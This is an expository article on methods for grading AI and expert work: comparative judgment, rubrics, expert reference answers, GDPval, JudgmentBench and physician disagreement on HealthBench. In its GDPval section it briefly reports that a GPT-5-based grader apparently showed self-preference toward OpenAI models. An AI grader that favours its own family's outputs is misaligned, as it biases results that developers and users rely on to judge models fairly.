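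Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that choosing pairs this way can inflate the reliability figure. They got values above 0.8 even from random data. The figure estimates how much of the spread in the essays' positions is real, and adaptive pairing can exaggerate that spread. If all the essays are equally good and the judges decide by coin toss, an essay that happens to win its first three comparisons will then mostly meet other early winners. It wins about half of those comparisons, and the model counts this as evidence that the essay is strong. Because the essay rarely meets the early losers again, few later results correct the overestimate.

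Kimbell (2022), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, supports the method but accepts that its adaptive part had a problem. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, found the same problem with 150 real English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing. If the adaptive scores had really been that much more reliable, they should have predicted the pupils' other English results better, but they predicted them less well.

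This criticism applies only to adaptive pairing, but Benton and Gallacher also questioned whether comparing essays itself makes the scores more predictive. The comparison scores predicted pupils' other results better than a single examiner's marks did, but each essay had been compared about 13 times, by different judges, and a statistical model had combined their decisions. To separate the effect of comparing from the effects of multiple judges and the model, they used marks that 17 other examiners had given the same 150 essays, one essay at a time. For every comparison in the random-pairing study, they looked up one examiner's marks for the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, breaking ties at random. Then they fitted the same kind of model. These artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' other results about as well as the real ones.

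On that evidence, the gain came from having many judgments per essay and from a model that adjusts for how lenient or severe each examiner is. Rescaling each examiner's marks to the same average and spread removed almost half of random-pairing comparison's lead over single marking.

A judge took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays, while marking one took about 7 minutes by the examiners' own rough estimates. But there were 13.4 comparisons per essay, each shared between two essays, so the judges spent around 23 minutes on every essay, more than three times as long as marking it once. Evening out severity probably matters less too when one model does all the grading, as long as the model is equally strict with every answer.

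### JudgmentBench

JudgmentBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, avoids most of these complications. It covers 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed the rubrics.

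To compare the two methods, Yang and colleagues needed answers whose order of quality they knew without using either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write these answers instead of relying on court results, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. They prompted it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience considered the resulting differences realistic for junior lawyers' work. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single draft.

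Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the differences subtle. As a check, they had GPT-5.4 compare 100 pairs, and it preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69. Other ways of varying quality produced agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers feared that such pairs would make comparison too easy.

The graders were 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms and 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, an attorney received three answers, one from each level, and either scored each answer on the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Attorneys alternated between the two methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

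Attorneys who compared two answers directly picked the higher-level one 66.9% of the time, while attorneys who used the rubric gave the higher-level answer the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would have given 50%. The gap between the two methods is 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison against 4.73 minutes per rubric score.

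Yang and colleagues pooled all the attorneys' judgments on each task and correlated the resulting ranking with the intended one. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for pairwise comparison and 0.150 for rubrics.

The objection from essay marking is weak here because both methods used three judgments per attorney and task, and an attorney who was lenient with the rubric would have been lenient with all three answers.

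Eight model graders repeated the exercise, and all eight recovered the intended order more often by comparing. These are the attorneys' results and those of five of the models:

| Grader | Higher level wins, comparison | Higher level wins, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
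| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

### How large the gap is

The two rank correlations make the methods look much further apart than the 13-point gap does, mostly because they pool the same judgments. About 17 attorneys judged each pair of levels on each task. If each attorney chooses correctly 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority is right about 64% of the time. With only three levels, one pair in the wrong order also lowers a task's rank correlation a lot, because without ties the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

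The pooled figure applies to a benchmark that uses 17 attorneys per pair, while the 66.9% applies when a single attorney compares two memos. Two attorneys who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers. Adding attorneys wouldn't necessarily correct the rubric rankings. Yang and colleagues point out that averaging removes noise, but that the average will converge on the wrong order if the criteria miss what separates the levels.

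The rubrics seem to have largely missed the differences in quality between answers. When answers were compared one criterion at a time, the higher-level and lower-level answers received the same points about three quarters of the time. Where the points differed, the higher-level answer scored better only slightly more often. Excellent answers beat intermediate ones in 14.1% of all comparisons and lost in 10.5%. The scores were not bunched at the top, so the tasks were not simply too easy. In five rubrics that Yang and colleagues examined closely, 80% of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those matched completeness. A criterion for mentioning a risk won't separate two memos that both mention it, even if one analyses it much better.

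This could be an example of experts failing to write down what they value, which would favor comparison, or these particular rubrics could have been weak. Shah and colleagues kept a clinical rubric only if it reproduced its author's own choice between two notes, and nearly half failed that test. Yang and colleagues describe no such filter for the legal rubrics, and they acknowledge that different rubrics might have done better.

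When GPT-5.4 was the grader, deductions were a large part of the problem. The points it awarded rose with the level of the answer, from an average of 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for the next level and 10.3 for excellent ones. But its deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, it ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%, but removing them barely improved the attorneys' rubric scores. Either GPT-5.4 penalises harmless material, or the "excellent" answers contain more mistakes. If the mistakes are real, the graders who preferred those answers in comparisons missed them or didn't mind them.

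### Length

Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and the answer with the higher intended level was longer in 99.3% of pairs. A grader that always picked the longer answer would have beaten every human and model in the table, so Claude Opus 4.8's 89% is weaker evidence of legal judgment than it looks.

Yang and colleagues tested this by having twelve attorneys return to judge 300 pairs they had seen before. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten the lower-level answer to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the attorneys now preferred the supposedly worse answer more often than not.

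To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. With $Q$ for quality apart from length and $L$ for length,

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Solving gives an $L$ of 13.3 percentage points and a $Q$ of 7.0. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

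The assumption could easily be wrong. A model told to write a longer memo may add useful analysis, in which case the rewritten answers were better as well as longer. The original data also provide some evidence against a crude length bias, because attorneys chose the higher level almost as often in the pairs with the smallest differences in length (64.0%) as in those with the largest (65.7%).

The timings make me-too reading of the longer answer hard to dismiss, however.

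The judges in Benton and Gallacher's study read 300 words a minute. At that pace, an attorney could read about 580 words in 1.92 minutes. In half of the pairs, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other, so an attorney could not have read even the extra text. Attorneys saw the same three answers in all three pairs, which saved some rereading, but many must have skimmed.

If two answers were equally long, the excellent one would win 57.0% of the time under the same assumption. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because longer answers probably score higher on rubrics too. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the length test with rubric scores.

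### Prompted quality and senior attorneys

Real memos are rarely better or worse in all six respects, so Yang and colleagues generated answers that were stronger in some respects than in others and had GPT-5.4 grade 1,500 pairs both ways. It chose the answer with the higher average level in 58% of comparisons and 45% of rubric scorings, about the same gap as before. No attorney graded these mixed answers, so people may have been responding to a style that goes with the word "excellent" in a prompt.

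Attorneys with at least 20 years' experience gained the least from comparing answers directly. They chose the higher-level answer in 55.7% of comparisons and 50.6% of rubric scorings, against 74.3% and 55.5% for attorneys with four to seven years' experience. This fits badly with the idea that comparison draws on expertise nobody can write down, because the most experienced attorneys should then have gained the most. The senior group had only seven attorneys, and they may have preferred shorter memos. But their weak preference for the "excellent" answers also raises the question of how good those answers were.

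Yang and colleagues think comparison is promising for similar legal work. They say its advantage could come from the lower mental effort, from qualities that rubrics leave out, or from weaknesses in these rubrics, but they can't tell which from their data. They lean towards the effort explanation because less experienced attorneys benefited too. They still see a use for rubrics in showing why one answer is better, and suggest that graders could read the criteria to prepare for a comparison instead of adding up points.

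### Paintings, rated and compared

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) measured how far experts agree when the same people judge the same works by rating and by pairwise comparison, which didn't require constructing any quality levels. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works, with five experts for each of three genres. They judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception (roughly, the mood and idea of the work) and overall quality. Each expert first rated every painting in the genre from 1 to 5, with sample paintings to illustrate the levels. After a two-day break, the same experts compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in that genre.

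The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than when they came from ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

The gain was largest for the vaguest qualities. On a variant of the same measure, the gain was 0.275 for overall quality and 0.258 for artistic conception, but 0.194 for brush technique and 0.181 for colour. This fits the idea that comparison helps most where experts find a standard hard to put into words. By analogy, it should help more in judging whether a reply reassures a frightened patient than in judging whether it mentions the INR.

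Each painting received one rating per expert for each quality but took part in about 24 comparisons, so the lead of comparisons over ratings could have come from the larger number of judgments. To check this, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into the choices they implied for the same 612 pairs. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.373 for real comparisons and 0.306 for implied ones, and the team concluded that the advantage comes from the method itself. However, the experts made the comparisons after the ratings, when they already knew the paintings, and this familiarity may have raised agreement.

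Comparing took 108 expert-hours in total, while rating took about 7. Three experts' ratings, which took about an hour and a half altogether, correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. One expert's comparisons, which took about seven hours, correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The two correlations are measured against different rankings, and three experts out of five naturally resemble the whole panel more than one does. Still, anyone with a fixed budget should consider hiring more raters before switching to comparisons on this scale.

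Zhao and colleagues kept the ratings because comparisons alone could not place a painting on the five-point scale. In each group, they used a few paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as fixed points, and used the comparisons to order the rest. Two ways of turning choices into scores gave results that differed on average by 0.16 points with the fixed points and 0.28 points without them.

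## The case for comparing each answer with an expert reference

Zhao and colleagues needed only a few paintings with agreed ratings to place all the others on a five-point scale. Supporters of reference-anchored comparison likewise use an expert's answer to each question as a fixed point.

The main argument for an expert reference is that comparing two AI replies doesn't show whether either is good enough. A grader may prefer one reply about warfarin to another when both are unsafe to send. If a physician wrote one of the two, the grader is comparing the AI's reply with the kind of advice a patient would otherwise get. The physician's reply also contains medical knowledge that the grader may lack. In Lin's exam experiment, judges agreed much less without the official answer.

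A fixed expert answer also makes the win rate easier to interpret. A medical director can use the finding that graders preferred the model's replies to physicians' in half of all cases, but would struggle to interpret a Bradley-Terry strength of 0.7.

Supporters also argue that an anchor saves money, because each new system adds only one comparison per question. That is true for someone who keeps adding systems, but not for someone who wants a precise ranking of a fixed set of ten. Suppose the ten systems and the anchor are about equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, measuring the difference between two systems with a given precision then takes about 2.2 times as many comparisons with an anchor as it would if the comparisons were spread evenly over all pairs of systems. This is because a comparison between two systems is evidence about both of them, while a comparison with the anchor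 is evidence about only one.

### Four ways to use a fixed answer

In the simplest design, the grader receives the question with the candidate's and the expert's answers, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A program then looks up which answer was the candidate's and adds up the results.

How the program counts ties can change the result a lot. A model with 70 wins, 15 ties and 15 losses scores 70% if ties count for nothing, 77.5% if they count as half a win, and 85% if they count as full wins. GDPval's public leaderboard shows scores with ties counted as nothing and as full wins, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

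A grader can also read the question, the expert's reference answer and two candidate answers, then pick the candidate closer to the reference. Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026) used this design in *SibylSense*, a method for generating rubrics automatically, to check whether training had improved a model. OpenAI's o4-mini compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, treating the expert reference as the gold standard. This works even for weak models, because two models might both lose to a physician every time, yet one could still come much closer to the physician's answer. However, an answer gets no extra credit for being better than the reference. If the physician forgot to warn the warfarin patient about ibuprofen, which also makes bleeding more likely, a candidate that includes the warning is further from the reference.

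Some evaluators compare each candidate with several anchors and show the grader each pair in both orders. With $W_a$ wins and $T_a$ ties in the two comparisons with anchor $a$, the candidate's score against that anchor is

$$s_a = \frac{W_a + \tfrac{1}{2}T_a}{2}.$$

The AI model's warfarin reply might do as follows against three anchors:

| Anchor | Reply shown first | Reply shown second | Score |
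|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's full reply | loss | loss | 0 |
| Last year's model | win | tie | 0.75 |
| "Get your INR checked this week" | win | win | 1 |

The average is 0.58. If a grader always picks whichever answer comes first, the candidate gets one win and one loss across the two orders, which averages 0.5, the same as two ties. With ten systems and three anchors, this design takes 60 comparisons per question, while comparing every pair of systems in both orders takes 90.

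Anchors written by models need no expert time, but beating last year's model doesn't make a reply safe. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, treat such comparisons as a supplement to expert labels. Suppose experts check 100 of 1,000 replies and accept 60%. Those 100 replies won 55% of their comparisons with an anchor, but all 1,000 won only 50%, so the experts probably happened to get a slightly better sample. The method corrects for this:

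$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_L - \beta\,(\bar S_L - \bar S_T).$$

Here $\bar Y_L$ is the experts' acceptance rate, $\bar S_L$ and $\bar S_T$ are the win rates in the checked sample and in the whole set, and $\beta$ reflects how closely winning is associated with expert approval. If $\beta$ is 0.6, the estimate is 60 − 0.6 × 5, or 57%. A grader that overrates every reply by ten points raises both win rates equally, so the estimate doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with definite right answers, such as mathematics problems, and it may work less well for long professional answers.

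The last design combines the reference with a rubric. For each criterion, the grader decides whether the candidate answer is better than the reference, worse, or the same, and the candidate gets 1, 0 or 0.5 times the criterion's weight. Against the physician's full reply, the AI model's warfarin reply would tie on the INR check (8 points) and plain language (2 points), and lose on explaining the interaction (6 points) and asking about bleeding (4 points). Its score would be (4 + 0 + 0 + 1)/20, or 25%, while 50% would mean it was as good as the physician's. A strict and a lenient grader would probably both give it 25%, although their scores were 30 percentage points apart when they graded the reply alone.

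Xu and colleagues use a variant in which a model scores the reference and the candidate separately on each criterion, and the higher score wins. In either version, "same" can mean that both answers did well or that both failed. If the physician had also forgotten the INR check, the AI model would still have got 4 of the 8 points for that check. "Same" may also be very common, since in JudgmentBench two answers of different quality got identical points on about three quarters of the criteria.

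### GDPval

For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had professionals turn their past work into tasks for AI models. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are published. On average, the professionals had 14 years' experience and took nearly seven hours to complete a task in the published set.

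Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the models' work with the original, without knowing which was which. Every model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three people judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model used about a working year of expert time.

The blinding wasn't perfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

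The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Experts most often rejected the models' work because it did not fully follow the instructions, but presentation mattered too. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that included an instruction to check its files for layout errors, and its win rate rose by 5 points.

Further experts also rated how bad GPT-5's losing work was. They judged about 29% of it bad or worse, including about 3% that was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would injure someone. They judged nearly half usable but weaker than the professional's work. In the other 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original verdict and thought GPT-5's work was better. So a win rate of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the work is unusable. It also doesn't distinguish a slightly clumsy memo from a dangerous one, since each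 counts as one loss.

### The automated grader

Because expert grading is so expensive, Patwardhan and colleagues also built a model grader based on GPT-5. They measured its agreement with the experts by coding each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the professional's was, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement on one comparison is

$$1 - |H - A|,$$

where $H$ is the expert's verdict and $A$ the grader's. If the expert prefers the model's work and the grader declares a tie, they agree by 0.5. On average the grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

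The gap of 5 points is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every pair a tie would always score at least 50%. Measured from 50%, the grader achieved about three quarters of the agreement that two experts did. Agreement is also easier to reach when the model is weak. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a grader that always picked the professional would have been right about most of them.

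The grader agreed less with the experts when it judged the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, because the grader is also an OpenAI model. Of the 220 tasks, they excluded 12 that the grader couldn't judge reliably, for example because it had no internet access, and they still recommend human experts.

Inspect Evals' *GDPval* page shows how much automated and expert grading can differ. The automated grader gave GPT-5 at low reasoning effort 47.3%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. The official leaderboard gives it 31.9% wins and 34.6% wins or ties, or about 33% if ties count as half. Self-preference may contribute to the gap, but ordinary errors could account for most of it. If the grader reversed 34% of the experts' verdicts, equally often whichever side had won, a true 33% would become about 45%. GPT-5 also had different tools in the two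 runs.

### GDPval since 2025

Models improved quickly against the fixed professional work. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) listed these shares of wins or ties:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 contained no GDPval score, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out.

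OpenAI still uses GDPval for research. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), its December study of business customers, linked larger GDPval gains to faster growth in the use of its strongest models. Across 19 types of department, the correlation between GPT-5.6's gains and the growth in usage was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the result doesn't establish that beating a professional's work predicts whether people want the model.

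### Saturation

As a model gets better, its win rate against a fixed anchor gets closer to 100%, and further improvement raises it less and less. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gain of 0.5 in strength multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. That raises a win rate of 50% to 62%. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1, and the same gain raises them to about 31 to 1, a win rate of 97%.

With $n$ questions and one verdict on each, the standard error of a win rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 200 questions, that is 3.5 points at 50% and 1.5 points at 95%. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the old one has to allow for the error in both win rates:

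| Old win rate | New win rate | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 85% | 90.3% | 5.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |

From 50%, the improvement is two and a half times its standard error and would usually be noticeable. From 95%, it is no larger than the standard error. Seeing it as clearly as at 50% would take about 1,300 questions, roughly the size of the full GDPval set. (These figures treat the two results as independent. If both models answer the same questions, some of the luck cancels out.)

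The leading models on GDPval were already hard to separate in April. If OpenAI used the 220 published tasks with one verdict each, the 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 has a standard error of 3.5 points. More verdicts per task would reduce this error somewhat. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI offers for harder questions and higher-accuracy work, scored 2.6 points below the ordinary GPT-5.5, a gap that could easily be chance.

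### When models outperform the expert

Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated saturation and suggested replacing the professionals' work with the output of increasingly strong models. If a model beats the expert 95% of the time, its answers can become the new reference. An equally strong model then has a win rate of 50%, and an improvement of 0.5 again raises the win rate by 12 points.

To keep comparing models with human experts after changing the anchor, evaluators have to measure how far the new anchor is ahead of the old one. If the new anchor wins 95% of 200 comparisons, its lead is 2.94 on the Bradley-Terry scale, with a standard error of 0.32. This uncertainty affects every model equally, so it doesn't change the ranking, but each change of anchor makes estimates of a model's lead over professionals less precise. The calculation also assumes that quality is a single number, but a model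 could beat the new anchor because of its layout and still be worse than the expert on substance.

Other tests have dropped the comparison with a human expert or made the tasks harder. AA-Briefcase, a test of realistic office tasks, uses Elo ratings, the chess version of the Bradley-Terry scale (The Decoder, *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*). For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. The best model scored only 12%.

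Saturation is mainly a problem for ranking models. A score of 95% is enough for a clinic that only wants to know whether a model's replies are at least as good as its physicians'. The clinic would learn more from reading the comparisons the model lost than from a finer scale, since some losses can be catastrophic, as a few of GPT-5's were.

A more serious problem arises when the reference is worse than the candidate answer. This is already likely to happen in medicine, since ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional. The candidate can still win a direct comparison if the grader recognises that it is better, but if the grader scores closeness to the reference, the candidate loses points for every improvement.

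### Sound answers that differ from the reference

Critics object that a reference is only one expert's solution. One physician might tell the warfarin patient to keep taking the antibiotic and get an early INR check, while another might first ask the prescriber about an antibiotic that interacts less with warfarin. Both approaches are defensible, but if the first physician wrote the reference, a grader that scores answers by their closeness to it will mark down the second approach. German examination law forbids human examiners to mark down a defensible answer for this reason.

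GDPval hides which answer is the expert's, so the grader can't defer to an answer just because an expert wrote it. This removes one cause of the bias, but it doesn't help when the grader has to know which answer is the reference.

The bias can also get into the criteria. Xu and colleagues rate a criterion by how much better the reference does on it than a set of candidate answers:

$$\Delta = v(\text{reference}) - \text{average } v(\text{candidates}),$$

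where $v$ is the degree to which an answer meets the criterion, from 0 to 1. Suppose the physician's reference doesn't ask about bleeding, but three of four AI replies do. The criterion "asks about bleeding" then gets 0 − 0.75, or −0.75, and the method gives it less weight, although it is a perfectly good criterion. Xu and colleagues accept this for a reason. They use the rubrics to train models, and a criterion that even the expert fails may reward some trick that has nothing to do with quality.

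One reply to the critics is to collect several references per question. A grader could compare an answer with each reference and keep the best match, so the answer would have to resemble only one accepted approach. Extra references add to the cost. In GDPval's published set, the professional's time for one task was worth about $361 at median wages, or about $79,000 for all 220 tasks. Three references per task would cost around $238,000. And if all three experts trained in the same tradition, their answers may leave out the same alternatives.

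Another reply is to give the grader a rubric beside the reference, so that it can judge answers on more than their resemblance to the reference. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, tested such a combination on 254 HealthBench conversations. They had GPT-4.1 copy a physician-reviewed reference answer but introduce exactly one clinically important flaw, such as a missing warning sign. A grader then scored both versions against a rubric, three times in each order, and the majority decided. The reference won 7.8 percentage points more often with rubrics that their system built from medical sources than with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote directly from the question, and its average lead was 8.7 points rather than 5.0.

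So the content of the rubric matters even when the expert's answer is one of the two being compared. But the reference was the right choice in every pair, so a grader that always chose it would have got a perfect result. The experiment therefore can't show whether a rubric keeps graders from rejecting sound answers that differ from the reference.

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) goes further and hides the reference from the grader that compares the answers. Three models propose criteria for each medical question, and a fourth removes any that contradict the reference or that fewer than three models support. The grader sees the question, the remaining criteria and two answers. It may also consider clear medical errors that the criteria don't cover, and its verdict counts only if it stays the same when the order of the answers is swapped. The warfarin reply that suggests another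 antibiotic could then win, unless one of the criteria rules it out.

Zhu and colleagues use these comparisons only to break ties between rubric scores when they train a model. Their rubric gives 1 for a correct point, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one, so an answer with two correct points and one error gets the same average as an answer with one correct point and two gaps, although a clinician would probably care about the difference. Adding the comparisons raised the trained model's score on HealthBench Hard from 36.4 to 39.0, but this result comes from a single training run and is only indirect evidence about grading quality.

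### The GR and Non-GR protocols

Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, measured the effect of a patient-specific standard when the grader has no reference answer. They call their two methods GR and Non-GR, where GR stands for "Gold Rubric", not "gold reference". Both methods are pointwise, so the study doesn't test reference-anchored comparison.

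Four open models recommended treatment for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. Each model worked once from the case alone and once with prepared reference documents, which should have improved its recommendations. The same four models then graded all the recommendations on seven questions, such as whether the treatment suited the patient's other illnesses and whether the doses were right. With different prompts and repeated runs, this produced 580,608 scores.

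Under GR, the grader had a rubric for the individual patient, based on the American Diabetes Association's standards and checked by three senior diabetologists. The grader gave each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and a program converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100. Under Non-GR, the grader gave a single score from 0 to 100, using its own medical knowledge and a general description of what high and low scores mean.

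| Range over the seven questions | Non-GR | GR |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 74–78 | 27–66 |
| Share of scores of 80 or more | 41–52% | 11–34% |
| Lead of recommendations written with documents | 10–17 points | 20–72 points |

The graders gave nearly every answer a decent score when they didn't have the patient's rubric. Adding the rubric made the range of the middle half of the scores 1.7 to 3.7 times as wide, and the lead of the better-informed recommendations 1.8 to 5.1 times as large. Average scores fell least on the question about other illnesses (8 points) and most on the one about cost-effectiveness (50 points). The cost question depends on South Korea's reimbursement rules, and a model is unlikely to have detailed information about them.

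These results agree with Lin's finding that graders need to be given the standard when they can't work it out themselves. The results probably overstate the benefit, though. Baek and colleagues say the lead is larger because recommendations written with the documents cover more of the rubric's items, so the rubric partly tests whether a model had the right documents. The two methods also differ in format, and adding up item scores may spread the results more than asking for one number does, whatever the items are.

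Adding the rubric even reversed the ranking of the two models on all seven questions. The graders scored Gemma-4's recommendations above Qwen-3.5's without the rubric and below them with it. The ranking with the rubric is more plausible, given who checked the rubric, but Baek and colleagues didn't compare the scores with clinicians' judgments of the same recommendations. They leave that for future work, along with separating the effect of the rubric's content from the effect of the scoring format.

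## How far experts agree with each other, and model graders with experts

Comparing a model grader with clinicians is informative only if the clinicians agree with one another. If they would also disagree about whether "can affect your warfarin" explains the interaction, the gap between the strict and the lenient grader isn't due to grader error.

### Where physicians split

To check its model grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 of HealthBench's criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer judged on one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

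Agreement of 77.5% sounds respectable. But the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.6%. Kappa is therefore only

$$\kappa = \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36.$$

Some cases had more than two physicians. Counting pairs of physicians instead of cases gives 22.0% disagreement and a kappa of 0.38. Low agreement is common in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which kappa for major depression was 0.28.

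Most of the many possible explanations tested for the physicians' disagreements explained very little. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Criteria that call for a value judgment drew somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording of the criteria and the length of the answers together accounted for about 1% of the disagreement.

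The quality of the answer matters more. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split over middling ones. This pattern is partly true by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of physicians' verdicts that were favourable, and a split vote pulls that share towards the middle. In an analysis that removed much of this overlap, the effect was weaker but still present.

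Missing information also matters. For some of the questions, a separate group of physicians' labels recorded what kind of uncertainty was involved:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a split (28 to 72 in the last row) with the odds in the first row. Physicians apparently agree quite well on how to respond when medicine has no firm answer, but less well when they have to guess who is asking. If the warfarin patient doesn't mention her last INR, one physician may picture a stable patient and another a patient close to bleeding, so they will disagree on whether a reply that says "some time next week" meets the criterion "advises an early INR check".

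The comparison doesn't seem to hold the criteria constant, though. Questions with missing context may have criteria that are harder to judge. Context seeking had the most disagreement of HealthBench's seven themes, at 30.0%.

### How much of the variation is disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 15.8% of the variance in physicians' verdicts to the criterion and 2.4% to the physician's general leniency. The remaining 81.8% is a "case-level residual", which they interpret as noise from physicians reacting differently to the same case, or from one physician judging it differently on different days.

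Their statistical model can't support that interpretation, because it has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. Suppose one reply explains the warfarin interaction and another doesn't. Even if every physician passes the first and fails the second, the model counts the difference as residual, because the criterion and the physicians haven't changed.

The published figures are enough for a rough correction. If "met" is 1 and "not met" is 0, the variance between physicians who judge the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree:

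$$\sigma^2_{\text{same case}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.220 = 0.110.$$

The total variance is 0.181, so disagreement about the same case makes up about 61% of it, including the 2.4% from leniency.

| Source of variance | Published model | With the case separated |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Physician's general leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Differences between answers that physicians agree on | in the residual | about 23% |
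| Other disagreement about the same case | in the residual | about 59% |

More than a quarter of the supposed noise is therefore agreement about which answers are better. Disagreement is still the largest part, but little of it comes from differences in leniency, so replacing harsh graders with mild ones wouldn't help much.

Borgohain and Mariathas also conclude that about 97% of the disagreement remains unexplained, since their best predictors each account for about 3%. That sounds more hopeless than it is. In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two physicians, and even if the profession is evenly divided on a case, two physicians will agree half the time. With an overall disagreement rate of 22%, someone who knew exactly how divided physicians were on every case could explain at most

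$$\frac{0.22 \times (0.50 - 0.22)}{0.22 \times (1 - 0.22)} \approx 36\%$$

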